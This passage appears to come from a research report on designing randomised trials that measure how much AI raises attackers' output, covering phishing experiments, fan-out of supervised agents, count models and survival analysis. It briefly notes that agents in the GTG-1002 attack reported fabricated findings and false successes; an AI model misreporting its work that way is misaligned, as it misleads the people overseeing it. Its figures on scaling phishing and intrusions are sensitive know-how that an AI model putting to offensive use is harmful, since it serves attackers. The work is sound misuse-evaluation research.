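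The experiment compared an AI partner with a human one. It had no arm where people worked alone, so it can't provide an uplift ratio for AI. Someone working alone might have made more than 3.9 ads because they would not have spent time coordinating with a partner.

Ju and Aral's software timestamped every keystroke, message, edit and image selection. People with an AI partner sent 62% more messages and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. The agent wrote 58% of the text on average, compared with the 50% that a human partner writes by definition. Researchers could therefore see people shift from writing to giving instructions without asking them about it afterwards. Among those working with AI, people who delegated more submitted fewer ads. That comparison isn't randomised, but it is a reason not to use the share of work delegated as a measure of output.

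The researchers also discouraged participants from submitting many bad ads by offering $100 prizes and telling them that more ads would improve their chances, "but not if the ads are of low quality". About 1,200 other people then rated the ads. They gave the AI-assisted ads higher scores for text and lower scores for images, and were equally likely to say they would click on either kind.

Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they received 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of ad showed no significant difference in click rate, cost per click or viewing time. The click-rate estimate makes a difference of more than about 5% in either direction unlikely. However, the analysis adjusts for the raters' scores, so it compares ads of similar rated quality. Ju and Aral argue that better text and worse images roughly cancelled out in the unadjusted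 totals.

A misuse trial needs to measure both quantity and performance in this way. If ads perform equally well and each gets the same exposure, 50% more ads yield about 50% more clicks. In the risk models' terms, volume rises while efficacy stays the same. The count could still overstate the gain if many outputs are nearly identical. The AI-assisted ads resembled one another more than the human ones did, and similar messages in a phishing campaign could be easier to filter.

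### From writing code to releasing software

Forty minutes is too short to show what happens when people use AI for months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging.

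In a study by He and colleagues, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate of the gain was smaller, at 1.46 times. Two other methods gave even smaller effects, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

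Output rose by only about 12% when developers started using AI and took around nine months to double. A trial that lasts a few days might therefore miss most of the gain. Better models came out during the same months, so the data cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of better tools. The developers don't seem to have raised their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

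More pull requests do not necessarily mean that users get more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several stages of production, using data on more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the cumulative effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

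| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A researcher who counted commits would report a 180% increase, while one who counted releases would report 30%. Releases are still an intermediate result. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use of new apps in the three months after launch. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

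Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks where people still have to do part of the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not easily. A simplified version of their model shows what follows:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

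The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are an assumption for this example. If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code alone raises output by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by at most 26%, because somebody still has to review the code and prepare the release.

He and colleagues saw such a bottleneck form at the company they studied. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews covered much of the gap.

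Other studies also suggest that people struggle to keep up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human review generally became less common as signs of AI automation increased. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, though it was only about 50% before AI agents were in use. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no such increase, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

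Attacks have similar stages. AI can produce scans, drafted messages and exploit attempts in huge numbers, but someone may still have to check the results, as GTG-1002's operators did, or negotiate a ransom. A study that counts early steps could therefore greatly overstate the gain in completed attacks.

We can't tell from the software estimates how large this gap would be for attackers, who may be able to skip checks that a company needs. Even the company in He and colleagues' study kept up partly by reducing human review, which shows that people can get around a bottleneck by accepting less scrutiny. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, but this is only weak evidence that the review was unnecessary, since some defects take a long time to appear.

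### METR's trouble with timing single tasks

As developers got used to agents, METR found it harder to measure how much AI helped them. Its randomised experiment in early 2025 found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%). In August 2025, METR began a second experiment, in which 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

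In the new study, the ten developers who had returned from the earlier one took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant, and in February 2026 METR said it considered the data unreliable and would change the design.

The main reason was that developers avoided the condition without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR assigned those tasks to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. The experiment therefore tended to lose the people and tasks AI helped most, so METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which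 probably discouraged some participants.

Parallel agents created a different problem, because some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running and then found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Suppose a developer starts an agent on one task, spends the next hour on another, and then needs ten minutes to check the agent's work. The first task took 70 minutes from start to finish but perhaps 15 minutes of attention. Counting the full 70 minutes makes AI look slow and counts the hour spent on the other task twice. Counting only attention requires a record of what the developer was doing throughout.

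Overlapping tasks also weaken the comparison between conditions. If one task allows AI and the next does not, a person may spend the time an agent saves on the first task working on the second. The two conditions then affect each other, even though METR assigned them at random. Counting everything a person finishes in a fixed number of hours avoids dividing those hours among tasks, but the whole period then has to be under one condition.

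One alternative METR proposes is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. METR says this design would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but would make recruitment harder and detect effects less reliably with the same number of people. Other options include shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants don't choose. These suit a misuse trial, since researchers have to supply the targets anyway. Participants who dislike working without AI could still drop out of the control group or put in less effort, so researchers would need to report how many did.

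### Success, time and cost in automated phishing

Phishing experiments come closest to measuring misuse in this way. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested emails on 101 volunteers, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked the link. They also measured how much human work a tailored message took.

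| Email | Recipients who clicked | Human time per tailored message |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | Not measured |
| Written by human experts | 54% | About 34 minutes (separate test) |
| AI with a human check | 56% | 2 minutes 41 seconds |
| Fully automated AI | 54% | None; about 4 cents in model fees |

By success rate alone, AI offered almost no uplift over the human experts, but it would produce far more clicks per hour of human work. At 34 minutes per message and a 54% click rate, an expert would get about one click per hour. AI with a human check would get about 12.5, or 13 times as many.

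That calculation combines measurements of different emails, though. The researchers got the figure of 34 minutes by researching and writing to four targets by hand, but they did not test whether those messages worked. The experts' email that achieved 54% was a single text sent to everyone in its group of about 25. It therefore took much less than 34 minutes of human time per recipient, so the true advantage of AI in this experiment could have been small. Heiding and colleagues expect a shared email to work less well on a larger and more varied audience, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

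The groups were also small. A 54% click rate among about 25 people is consistent with a true rate of roughly 35% to 71%. For the fully automated emails, clicks per hour of human work would be infinite, because the measured human time is zero when it leaves out building the tool and choosing the targets. Including that set-up time would give a usable rate, which would rise with each additional message because the set-up happens only once.

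These results are dated, since the emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Heiding and colleagues' journal version, published in June 2026, reports the same 101 participants and click rates, so it is not a replication. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 7,700 participants, using their email addresses to search for personal information. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, the personalised messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each. This comparison shows the value of cheap personalisation, but not how much better an operator does with AI than without it.

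In both experiments, the researchers set the number of people who would receive each kind of email, so they could measure clicks per message but not how many messages operators could produce. To measure throughput, they would have to give operators equal working time, let the number of messages vary, and compare the number of successful messages using a statistical model suited to counts.

More personalisation also doesn't guarantee a better message. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 working adults AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. Each additional level raised by 28% the odds that someone said they would click, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were simulated, so their answers can't be treated as real clicks. Still, an operator who sends thousands of tailored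 messages without checking them will send some with errors that reveal the scam.

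## How to measure operations per operator

A trial can measure a gain in output only if participants can finish more than one operation. One way is to give each participant a fixed shift and a long queue of simulated targets, let them work on several at once, and count the operations they complete. No known study has used this whole design for cyberattacks, but its parts come from software experiments, research on people who supervise several robots, and standard statistical methods for count data.

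In a close equivalent, *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), 12 people guided two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze in eight-minute sessions. Participants gained a point for each object they brought out and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. *ParallelPilot* used a similar format for programming, with 20-minute sessions and a queue of tickets, and let participants run several AI agents. Neither experiment had an arm without automation, so neither gives an uplift ratio for AI.

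METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of its own staff working with Claude Code. It concluded that trials that give developers one task at a time may understate the effect of AI, and that future trials should let people work on several at once.

### The shift and the queue

Researchers would define an operation, such as retrieving a marked file from a simulated company network. They would then build many networks that take roughly equal work and have people outside the trial attempt them, as two developers did for *ParallelPilot*. Each participant would receive the networks in random order, so that neither arm tends to get easier ones. The networks should not be copies of one another, because if the same flaw opens all of them, participants can finish each one after the first in seconds by rerunning a script, and the trial would measure how fast they do that.

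The queue has to be longer than anyone can finish. With the *ParallelPilot* tool, people completed 1.36 times as many tickets as without it, but 1.64 times as many per minute, because most ran out of tickets early. Dividing by the time they took recovers part of the gain that the ticket count misses, though nobody knows whether they could have kept up that pace. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood saw the same problem in a simulated search task. As the targets ran out, people used fewer robots, even if they could have handled more.

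Every participant would work the same number of hours, and all of that time would count, including set-up, waiting and failed attempts. The shift should be several times as long as a typical operation. Suppose an agent needs four hours per operation and a participant runs five agents at once. In an eight-hour shift, the participant can finish two rounds of five operations, or 1.25 operations per hour. In a six-hour shift, the participant can finish only one round and seems a third less productive.

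Participants would decide how many targets to work on at once and when to give up on one. They also need a reason to try hard. Some of Olsen and Wood's volunteers waited out the session and collected their money, and people kept more robots busy once the researchers held races with cash prizes. In a misuse trial, a bonus for each completed operation would also resemble a criminal's incentive.

A separate server would confirm each completion by checking for a hidden string unique to the target, because agents can report false successes, as Anthropic found in the GTG-1002 case.

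Researchers would randomly assign each person to one arm for the whole shift. A crossover design, in which each person works in both arms, usually needs fewer people, but habits from the first arm can carry over to the second. Six of the eight people who used the *ParallelPilot* tool first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the same model version throughout a trial and monitoring whether participants follow the rules on AI use.

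### Why the comparison arm needs scripts and scanners

The trial would have three arms. Operators in the first would use ordinary automation, such as vulnerability scanners, scripts and a scheduler that runs them against many targets. Operators in the second would have the same tools plus an AI chatbot, and those in the third would have the same tools plus AI agents. The chatbot and the agents should use the same model, so that the difference between those two arms shows what delegation adds. RAND's retest with Claude Code could not isolate that effect.

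Attackers could reach many targets long before generative AI, and even the GTG-1002 group relied mostly on standard tools. If the comparison arm works by hand, the measured uplift from AI will therefore include gains that scripts already provide. For example, if people completed 2 operations per shift by hand, 10 with scripts and 20 with agents, the uplift ratio for agents would be 10 compared with manual work but only 2 compared with scripts.

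Participants in the comparison arm must also be able to use their tools. Novices who have never run a scanner would in effect work by hand, so researchers should provide working scripts, train everyone on them, and recruit people who can already complete an operation unaided. This makes the trial less informative about novices, but counting operations is of little use for people who cannot finish one.

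### Fan-out

The idea of fan-out comes from research on robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it with a formula that, with agents in place of robots, is:

fan-out = (time an agent runs alone + attention it needs) / attention it needs

If an agent runs alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, a person can attend to five others while it runs, so fan-out is 6. In Anthropic's first example from GTG-1002, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The extremes are:

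lowest: (60 + 10) / 10 = 7

highest: (240 + 2) / 2 = 121

The range is this wide because the lowest figure combines the shortest run with the most attention, and the highest combines the longest run with the least. Anthropic does not say which run times went with which attention times.

Even 7 is more than people usually manage in programming. METR's staff averaged about 1 to 2.3 main agents at a time, and *ParallelPilot* participants reached an average peak of 3.25 with the tool. But neither group was trying to run as many agents as possible, and programming may need closer attention than network scanning.

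*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats the formula as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. The bound assumes that each robot needs help only when the operator is free, but robots often have to wait. In Crandall and Cummings' maze, robots in teams of two waited about 9 seconds between instructions, while those in teams of eight waited about 68 seconds, roughly half their time. Teams of eight collected about as many objects as teams of six. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that including waiting time lowered the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%, and by 36% even in a highly automated system.

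Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, considers the older fan-out models too optimistic because they mix up what the robot can do with how the person behaves. But the fan-out formula can also underestimate how many robots a person can manage. Crandall and Cummings' participants did best with four to six robots. The formula predicted 2.45 using times from two-robot teams and 4.32 using times from eight-robot teams. People with only two robots checked on them sooner, which made the robots seem to need more supervision than they did.

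A trial can avoid the formula by measuring fan-out directly. Olsen and Wood gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and recorded how many were active on average. The average ranged from 1.5 for simple robots among many obstacles to 9.1 for robots that planned their own routes among fewer obstacles. Researchers could similarly give participants more agents than they can supervise and count how many are making progress. They would have to exclude from the count any agents that keep retrying a step that cannot work.

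A high fan-out doesn't necessarily mean high output. When Olsen and Wood made one type of robot five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6, because fast robots need new instructions sooner. Suppose an operation takes ten hours by hand or one hour of attention with an agent. If the agent runs alone for 20 hours, fan-out is 21, and if it runs alone for 2 hours, fan-out is 3. In both cases, the operator spends one hour per operation instead of ten, so output can rise tenfold, although the operator has to run more copies of the slower agent to achieve this.

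### Amdahl's law and the human share

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If a share h of the work stays with a human and AI does the rest f times as fast, then:

gain = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / f)

For example, if 15% of the work stays with a human and AI does the rest five times as fast, the gain is 1 / (0.15 + 0.17), or about 3.1. However fast the AI becomes, the gain can't exceed 1 / h, where h is the share of the work that stays with a human. Anthropic estimated that humans contributed 10–20% of the total effort in GTG-1002, which would put the maximum gain between 5 and 10 times.

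Anthropic's figure of 10–20% human effort gives a ratio of 5 to 10, far below the highest fan-out of 121, although both calculations divide 1 by a human share. At a fan-out of 121, a person's attention takes up 0.8% of the time, and at a fan-out of 7, about 14%. The shares differ because the fan-out figures come from one phase, while the 10–20% covers the whole attack. Fan-out is also calculated from minutes, while Anthropic did not define its unit of "effort".

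Amdahl's law requires the share of the original, unaided job that a human still has to do, but Anthropic's figure is a share of the job as the group did it with AI. If Claude ran many scans that a human team would have skipped, the human share looks too small and the limit too high. Checking Claude's fabricated findings also took human time that an unaided attack would not have needed. The limit applies only while people keep doing their part, so an attacker who skips the checks could exceed it. The estimate of 5 to 10 is therefore a rough guide to what one group might have gained, and it can't replace a measurement.

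### Recording attention

To explain a gain in output, a trial has to record how much of the operator's time each operation takes. The software should log every message, command and approval, the target each one concerns, and when each agent is waiting for a reply. It should also record time spent on shared tools, such as a script that manages all the agents, so that researchers can divide that time among the operations.

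METR's transcript analysis handled overlapping work by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window once if the person typed at least one message in any session. This avoids double counting, but it is too coarse to measure brief approvals. Two minutes of attention could be counted as ten, which would lower the highest GTG-1002 fan-out from 121 to 25. The method also misses time someone spends reading an agent's output without typing.

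Better logs would only partly solve this problem. Olsen and Goodrich point out that most of the effort of supervising a robot is mental, so an observer can't easily tell whether the operator is thinking about the robot or daydreaming. They suggest giving operators a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and estimating their spare attention from how well they do it. In a misuse trial, the second task would reduce the number of operations people complete, so researchers should run it in a separate session.

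Uncertainty about attention doesn't affect the main result, since everyone works the same hours. The attention log helps explain any difference between the arms and predict what would happen with a longer shift or more agents.

### The count model

The main result would be a rate ratio, which is operations completed per operator-hour with AI divided by the same rate with ordinary automation. If 29 people with scripts complete 58 operations in one eight-hour shift each, and 29 people with agents complete 116, the rates are 0.25 and 0.5 per operator-hour, and the ratio is 2.

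The simplest statistical model for counts, the Poisson model, assumes that everyone in an arm completes operations at the same underlying rate. In practice, a few skilled people may do much of the work. A negative binomial model allows for this with a dispersion parameter k:

variance = mean + k × mean²

With k = 0.5 and a mean of 2 operations, the variance is 4, twice what the Poisson model assumes. This is the variance we would see if operators' underlying rates had a standard deviation of about 71% of the mean. Ignoring these differences would make the result look more precise than it is.

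A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = 7.85 × (1/m₀ + 1/m₁ + 2k) / (ln(m₁/m₀))²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the mean numbers of operations without and with AI. The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a doubling from 2 operations to 4 with k = 0.5, the result is 7.85 × 1.75 / 0.48, or about 29 people per arm. A trial that measures only task completion would need about 430 people per arm to detect a doubling in the completion rate from 5% to 10%.

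Counting explains only part of this difference, because the two trials also use tasks of very different difficulty. Under the same model, when the mean rises from 2 to 4, the share of people who complete at least one operation rises from 75% to 89%. A trial that recorded only this yes/no result would need about 117 people per arm, so counting reduces the required sample by a factor of about four. The rest of the difference comes from choosing a task that most people can complete. The next table repeats the comparison for other doublings, again with k = 0.5.

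| Mean operations, without and with AI | Share who complete none | People per arm, counting operations | People per arm, yes/no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.1 | 95% and 91% | 507 | 510 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 64% and 44% | 66 | 98 |
| 2 and 4 | 25% and 11% | 29 | 117 |
| 5 and 10 | 8% and 3% | 22 | 276 |

When nearly everyone scores zero, counting completed operations has almost no advantage over recording whether each person succeeded, because almost nobody completes a second operation. Counting repeated completions would have added almost nothing to the laboratory biology trial, where the completion rate was about 6%. Researchers should therefore run a pilot and, if most people finish nothing, make the targets easier or the shift longer.

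The figure of 29 depends on k, which nobody has measured for this kind of work. If k is 1, the trial needs 45 people per arm. A Poisson model, which sets k to zero, gives only 13, which would probably be too few. Researchers can reduce the unexplained variation by testing participants' skill beforehand and adjusting for the scores. With so few people, they should also check the approximation by simulation and recruit extra participants to allow for dropouts.

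Some goals require more than 29 people per arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, which raises the sample to 49 per arm. If people complete 4 operations with a chatbot and 6 with agents, detecting that difference takes about 68 people per arm at the usual significance level. A larger sample is also needed to measure the ratio precisely. In the earlier example with 29 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2 to 3.2, which is enough to show that AI increases output but too wide for a risk modeller to know by how much.

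### When more operations do not mean more harm

Critics can object that a count of operations is a poor measure of harm. People who handle many targets may do each one badly, defenders may notice the pattern and block them all, and some later steps, such as negotiating with victims, may not speed up at all. Earlier evidence supports each concern. Some developers told METR that the quality of their work depended on whether they used AI. Anthropic reports that GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. In software, AI increased output at early stages of production far more than it increased releases.

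Researchers can address the concern about quality by setting a minimum standard in advance. For example, an operation might count only if the participant retrieves the correct file and leaves the simulated company's systems working. The standard also affects how much agents seem to help. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues show that a robot needs attention more often when its operator requires better performance from it. A strict standard may therefore reduce fan-out, so researchers should report results for more than one standard.

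One defender should watch all of a participant's targets and block an address or stolen password on every target once it appears in an attack. This is more realistic than defending each network in isolation, which lets an operator repeat the same noisy mistake on all of them without consequence. Each participant should have a separate defender or automated defence, so that one person's mistakes don't affect another's score. Human defenders should not know which study arm their participant is in.

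Comparing defended with undefended targets would take a much larger trial. Suppose agents double output from 2 to 4 operations on undefended targets but give no advantage on defended ones. Detecting this difference would require about 62 people in each of four groups, or 248 in total, compared with 58 for the basic two-arm comparison. Defending every target would keep the trial smaller, but the study could not then measure how much the defence matters.

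For steps that don't scale, the main count should include only finished outcomes, with earlier stages reported separately. An operation that ends with a working password isn't finished if the attacker's aim is to steal data. Researchers should also report detections alongside completions instead of combining them into one score. Crandall and Cummings subtracted one point for each lost robot, but no obvious number of completed attacks makes up for one detection. A state spying on a government may abandon everything after being caught once, while a criminal using stolen accounts may hardly care.

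Even with these changes, the trial would not show how many operations criminals would choose to attempt. Defenders adapt over weeks, which a one-day trial can't reproduce. Researchers also can't ethically test how real victims respond to extortion, and simulated victims may pay more or less readily than real ones.

The extra operations may also be less valuable. METR warns that people often use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a small sample of one employee's work, such tasks made up about 47% of the time the work would have taken without AI. Attackers may likewise use their spare capacity on less valuable targets, but a study that uses a queue of comparable targets removes this difference by design.

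## How to measure time to campaign

A count of operations shows how much an operator gets done in a shift, but not how soon the attacks start to spread. Two operators can each complete five operations in an eight-hour shift, one by working at a steady pace and the other by spending six hours on a tool and then breaking into all five networks in the last two. If both continue at their latest pace, the first will complete five more in the next eight-hour shift and the second will complete 20. Defenders also care about the delay because it is the time they have to patch a flaw or warn others.

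Time to campaign is the time from receiving an assignment until a specified number of operations have reached a specified stage. For example, it could be the number of hours a participant needs to take a marked file from each of five simulated company networks. No known misuse trial uses this measure. It combines simulated networks from cybersecurity research with statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients take to recover or die.

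### The start, the stage and the number

The clock should start when a participant receives the assignment, so that the measured time includes the initial break-in, which Google's six-hour figure seems to leave out. As in a trial that counts operations, the stage each target must reach should be close to the attacker's goal, and a server should confirm when each target reaches it.

Researchers can divide the time to campaign into three parts. Preparation runs from the assignment to the first action against a target. The first operation runs from that action until one target reaches the stated stage, and expansion runs from then until the fifth target reaches it.

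AI may shorten these parts by different amounts. An operator builds most tools once, during preparation, and reuses them in later operations along with lessons from the first target. An AI system that writes tools quickly therefore saves time mainly at the start, while agents that handle several targets at once save time during expansion. An agent might also attack every network from scratch, which would make preparation short but leave the fifth operation about as slow as the first.

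The number of operations chosen affects the result. In an invented example, an operator without AI needs 4 hours to prepare, 2 hours for the first operation and 1.5 hours for each later one.

| Targets | Without AI | AI cuts preparation to 1 hour | AI cuts each later operation to 0.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours | 3 hours (2 times faster) | 6 hours (no change) |
| 5 | 12 hours | 9 hours (1.3 times) | 8 hours (1.5 times) |
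| 50 | 79.5 hours | 76.5 hours (1.04 times) | 30.5 hours (2.6 times) |

A trial that stopped at the first target would detect only the first kind of help, but the second matters much more to someone with 50 targets. Researchers should log the time of every completed operation to show how the advantage changes with the number of targets.

Comparing how long expansion takes in each arm is risky, because only people who complete a first operation begin expanding, and AI may change which people do. It is safer to compare the time from assignment to the first target, and from assignment to the fifth, for everyone in each arm.

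Five operations may not fit into one working day, but a longer session is feasible. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR3* (2025), an experiment for the US intelligence research agency IARPA, 20 skilled attackers each spent two eight-hour days on a simulated company network. The researchers were studying attackers' decisions, not the effect of AI.

### Participants who run out of time

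Researchers can average the times only if everyone reaches the goal. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that some people have usually not had the event of interest when a study ends, so their true times are unknown, or "censored". Leaving these people out removes the slowest participants. Time-to-event analysis, also called survival analysis, includes them by using the fact that they needed longer than the limit.

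A survival curve shows, at each moment, the share of people who have not yet reached the goal. It starts at 100% and steps down whenever somebody finishes. The name comes from studies of death, where the curve shows the share of people still alive. In a trial of attackers, a lower curve means faster attacks.

Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend summarising the curve with one number:

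restricted mean = average of (time to finish or time limit, whichever is smaller)

This equals the area under the survival curve up to the time limit. Suppose a trial has ten people in each arm and a limit of eight hours.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing times (hours) | 4, 6 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Unfinished after 8 hours | 8 people | 5 people |
| Average among finishers | 5.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
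| Restricted mean | 7.4 hours | 6.4 hours |

The restricted means are (4 + 6 + 8 × 8) / 10 = 7.4 hours without AI and (2 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 5 × 8) / 10 = 6.4 hours with it, so AI saves an average of one hour of an eight-hour day across everyone. If we count only those who finished, AI seems to save only 12 minutes.

The restricted mean does not estimate how long people would take with unlimited time. Some might never finish, and then the ordinary mean is infinite. *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* makes this point about patients who never recover, and suggests restricted means or medians instead. Here the median is 7 hours with AI, but the arm without AI has no median because only two of its ten members finished.

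The result also depends on the limit. With a limit of five hours, the restricted means would be 4.9 and 4.6 hours, a gap of only 0.3 hours. Researchers should choose the limit before the trial and state it next to the result.

Ten people per arm would be too few to rule out that AI made no difference, because the 95% confidence interval for the one-hour gap runs from about −0.7 to 2.7 hours. With the same spread of times, Royston and Parmar's sample-size formula gives about 50 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a one-hour gap at the usual 5% significance level.

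People who give up early need to be analysed differently from people who run out of time. The usual methods assume that those who leave are no different from those who stay, which *Statistical methods in randomised controlled trials for delirium* describes as central to these analyses. People who quit because they are stuck violate that assumption. Suppose four of the eight unfinished people without AI had walked out after three hours. A standard analysis would treat their later progress as unknown and assume they would have done as well as the six who stayed. The restricted mean would fall from 7.4 to 7.0 hours, so the unaided arm would look faster because people had given up. It makes more sense to record the full eight hours for an attacker who has abandoned the job.

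### "Times faster" figures that cover only finishers

AI can change who finishes as well as how fast they work. Suppose AI helped the two unaided finishers in the example finish an hour sooner, after 3 and 5 hours, and enabled three weaker participants to finish after 7 hours each. Finishers would average 5.8 hours with AI and 5.0 without it, so AI would appear to slow people down even though it slowed nobody.

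Trials of a weight-loss drug had a similar problem. Patients typically stopped taking the drug because they tolerated it badly, but stopped taking the placebo because it wasn't working. *Estimating and reporting treatment effects in clinical trials for weight management* advises against analysing only patients who complete treatment, because the people left in each arm are no longer comparable.

The speedups that Aguirre and colleagues report also cover only people who finished. They understate the gain if AI enabled slower people to finish, and overstate it if people with AI abandoned hard challenges sooner. To convert the speedups into restricted means, researchers would need the time limit and the number of people in each arm who did not finish.

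How researchers handle participants who don't finish a task matters more in some published productivity studies than in others. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports completion and time separately, which is good practice. It estimates that an AI design tool cut the time for the third task by 32%, but only 73% of participants completed that task. Handling the other 27% differently could change the estimate considerably. The choice would matter much less for the first two tasks, which more than 90% completed.

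*Echoes of AI* (2025), a programming trial, excluded people whose solutions failed its tests. It also removed recorded times of more than 16 hours as unreasonable. For the first task, five of these times came from people without AI and three from people with it. Some participants had probably left the clock running during long breaks, but any real times represented slow work, and removing them would tend to make the arm without AI look faster. A restricted mean with a 16-hour limit would have kept these people in the comparison without letting a forgotten clock dominate the result.

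Comparisons between years are even harder to interpret. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median solve in its competitions came after 1,564 minutes in 2024 and after 827 minutes in 2026. The median covers only recorded solves, and the company warns that the mix of challenges changed. Adding easy challenges would lower the median even if no team worked faster.

### What a longer trial costs

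In a study lasting several weeks, participants could build and improve tools, as real attackers do. But Paskov and colleagues found that longer studies are more prone to several problems that weaken the comparison between arms.

The AI can change during the trial. One expert's team was designing a cybersecurity study when a model it planned to use began refusing many more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone at the same point in their work, the comparison between arms can still be fair, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing product. If people start on different dates, an update reaches them at different points in their work, from the first day to the last.

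Participants assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. Suppose two of the ten unaided people in the earlier example secretly used AI and did as well, on average, as the AI arm. The unaided arm's restricted mean would fall from 7.4 to 7.2 hours, and the measured gain from AI would shrink from 1 hour to 0.8 hours. A bonus for completed operations gives unaided participants a reason to cheat.

A method that one participant discovers can spread through a group that trains together. Participants also get better at using AI over the weeks, so an early and a late operation by the same person are not equivalent.

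The remedies work better for some of these problems than for others:

- **Fixed versions.** Researchers can ask the developer to keep one version of the model available throughout. They also need to fix the safety filters, instructions and agent software around it, since a change to any of these can alter the results. An open-weight model that researchers run themselves avoids relying on the developer, but it may be weaker than the model they want to study.
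- **Monitored access.** Restricted laptops, blocked websites and activity logs make cheating harder. An amnesty after the trial, when people can admit to using AI without penalty, helps researchers learn how much happened anyway.
- **Staggered entry.** Scheduling the arms at different times reduces contact between them. But if all the unaided people go first, any change in the world between the two periods looks like an effect of AI. Each wave should therefore include both arms, on separate days or at separate sites, and everyone should get the same number of hours.
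- **Recorded skill with AI.** *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring this before assignment and, in trials with fewer than 500 people, randomising within groups of similar skill. A second measurement at the end would show how much people had learned.

Researchers should also analyse participants in the arm they were assigned to, as the same guidelines recommend for the main result. *Echoes of AI* instead moved a participant who admitted using AI into the AI arm. Moving one person hardly matters, but if the most determined or desperate participants cheat, moving them all would make the arms differ in more than access to AI.

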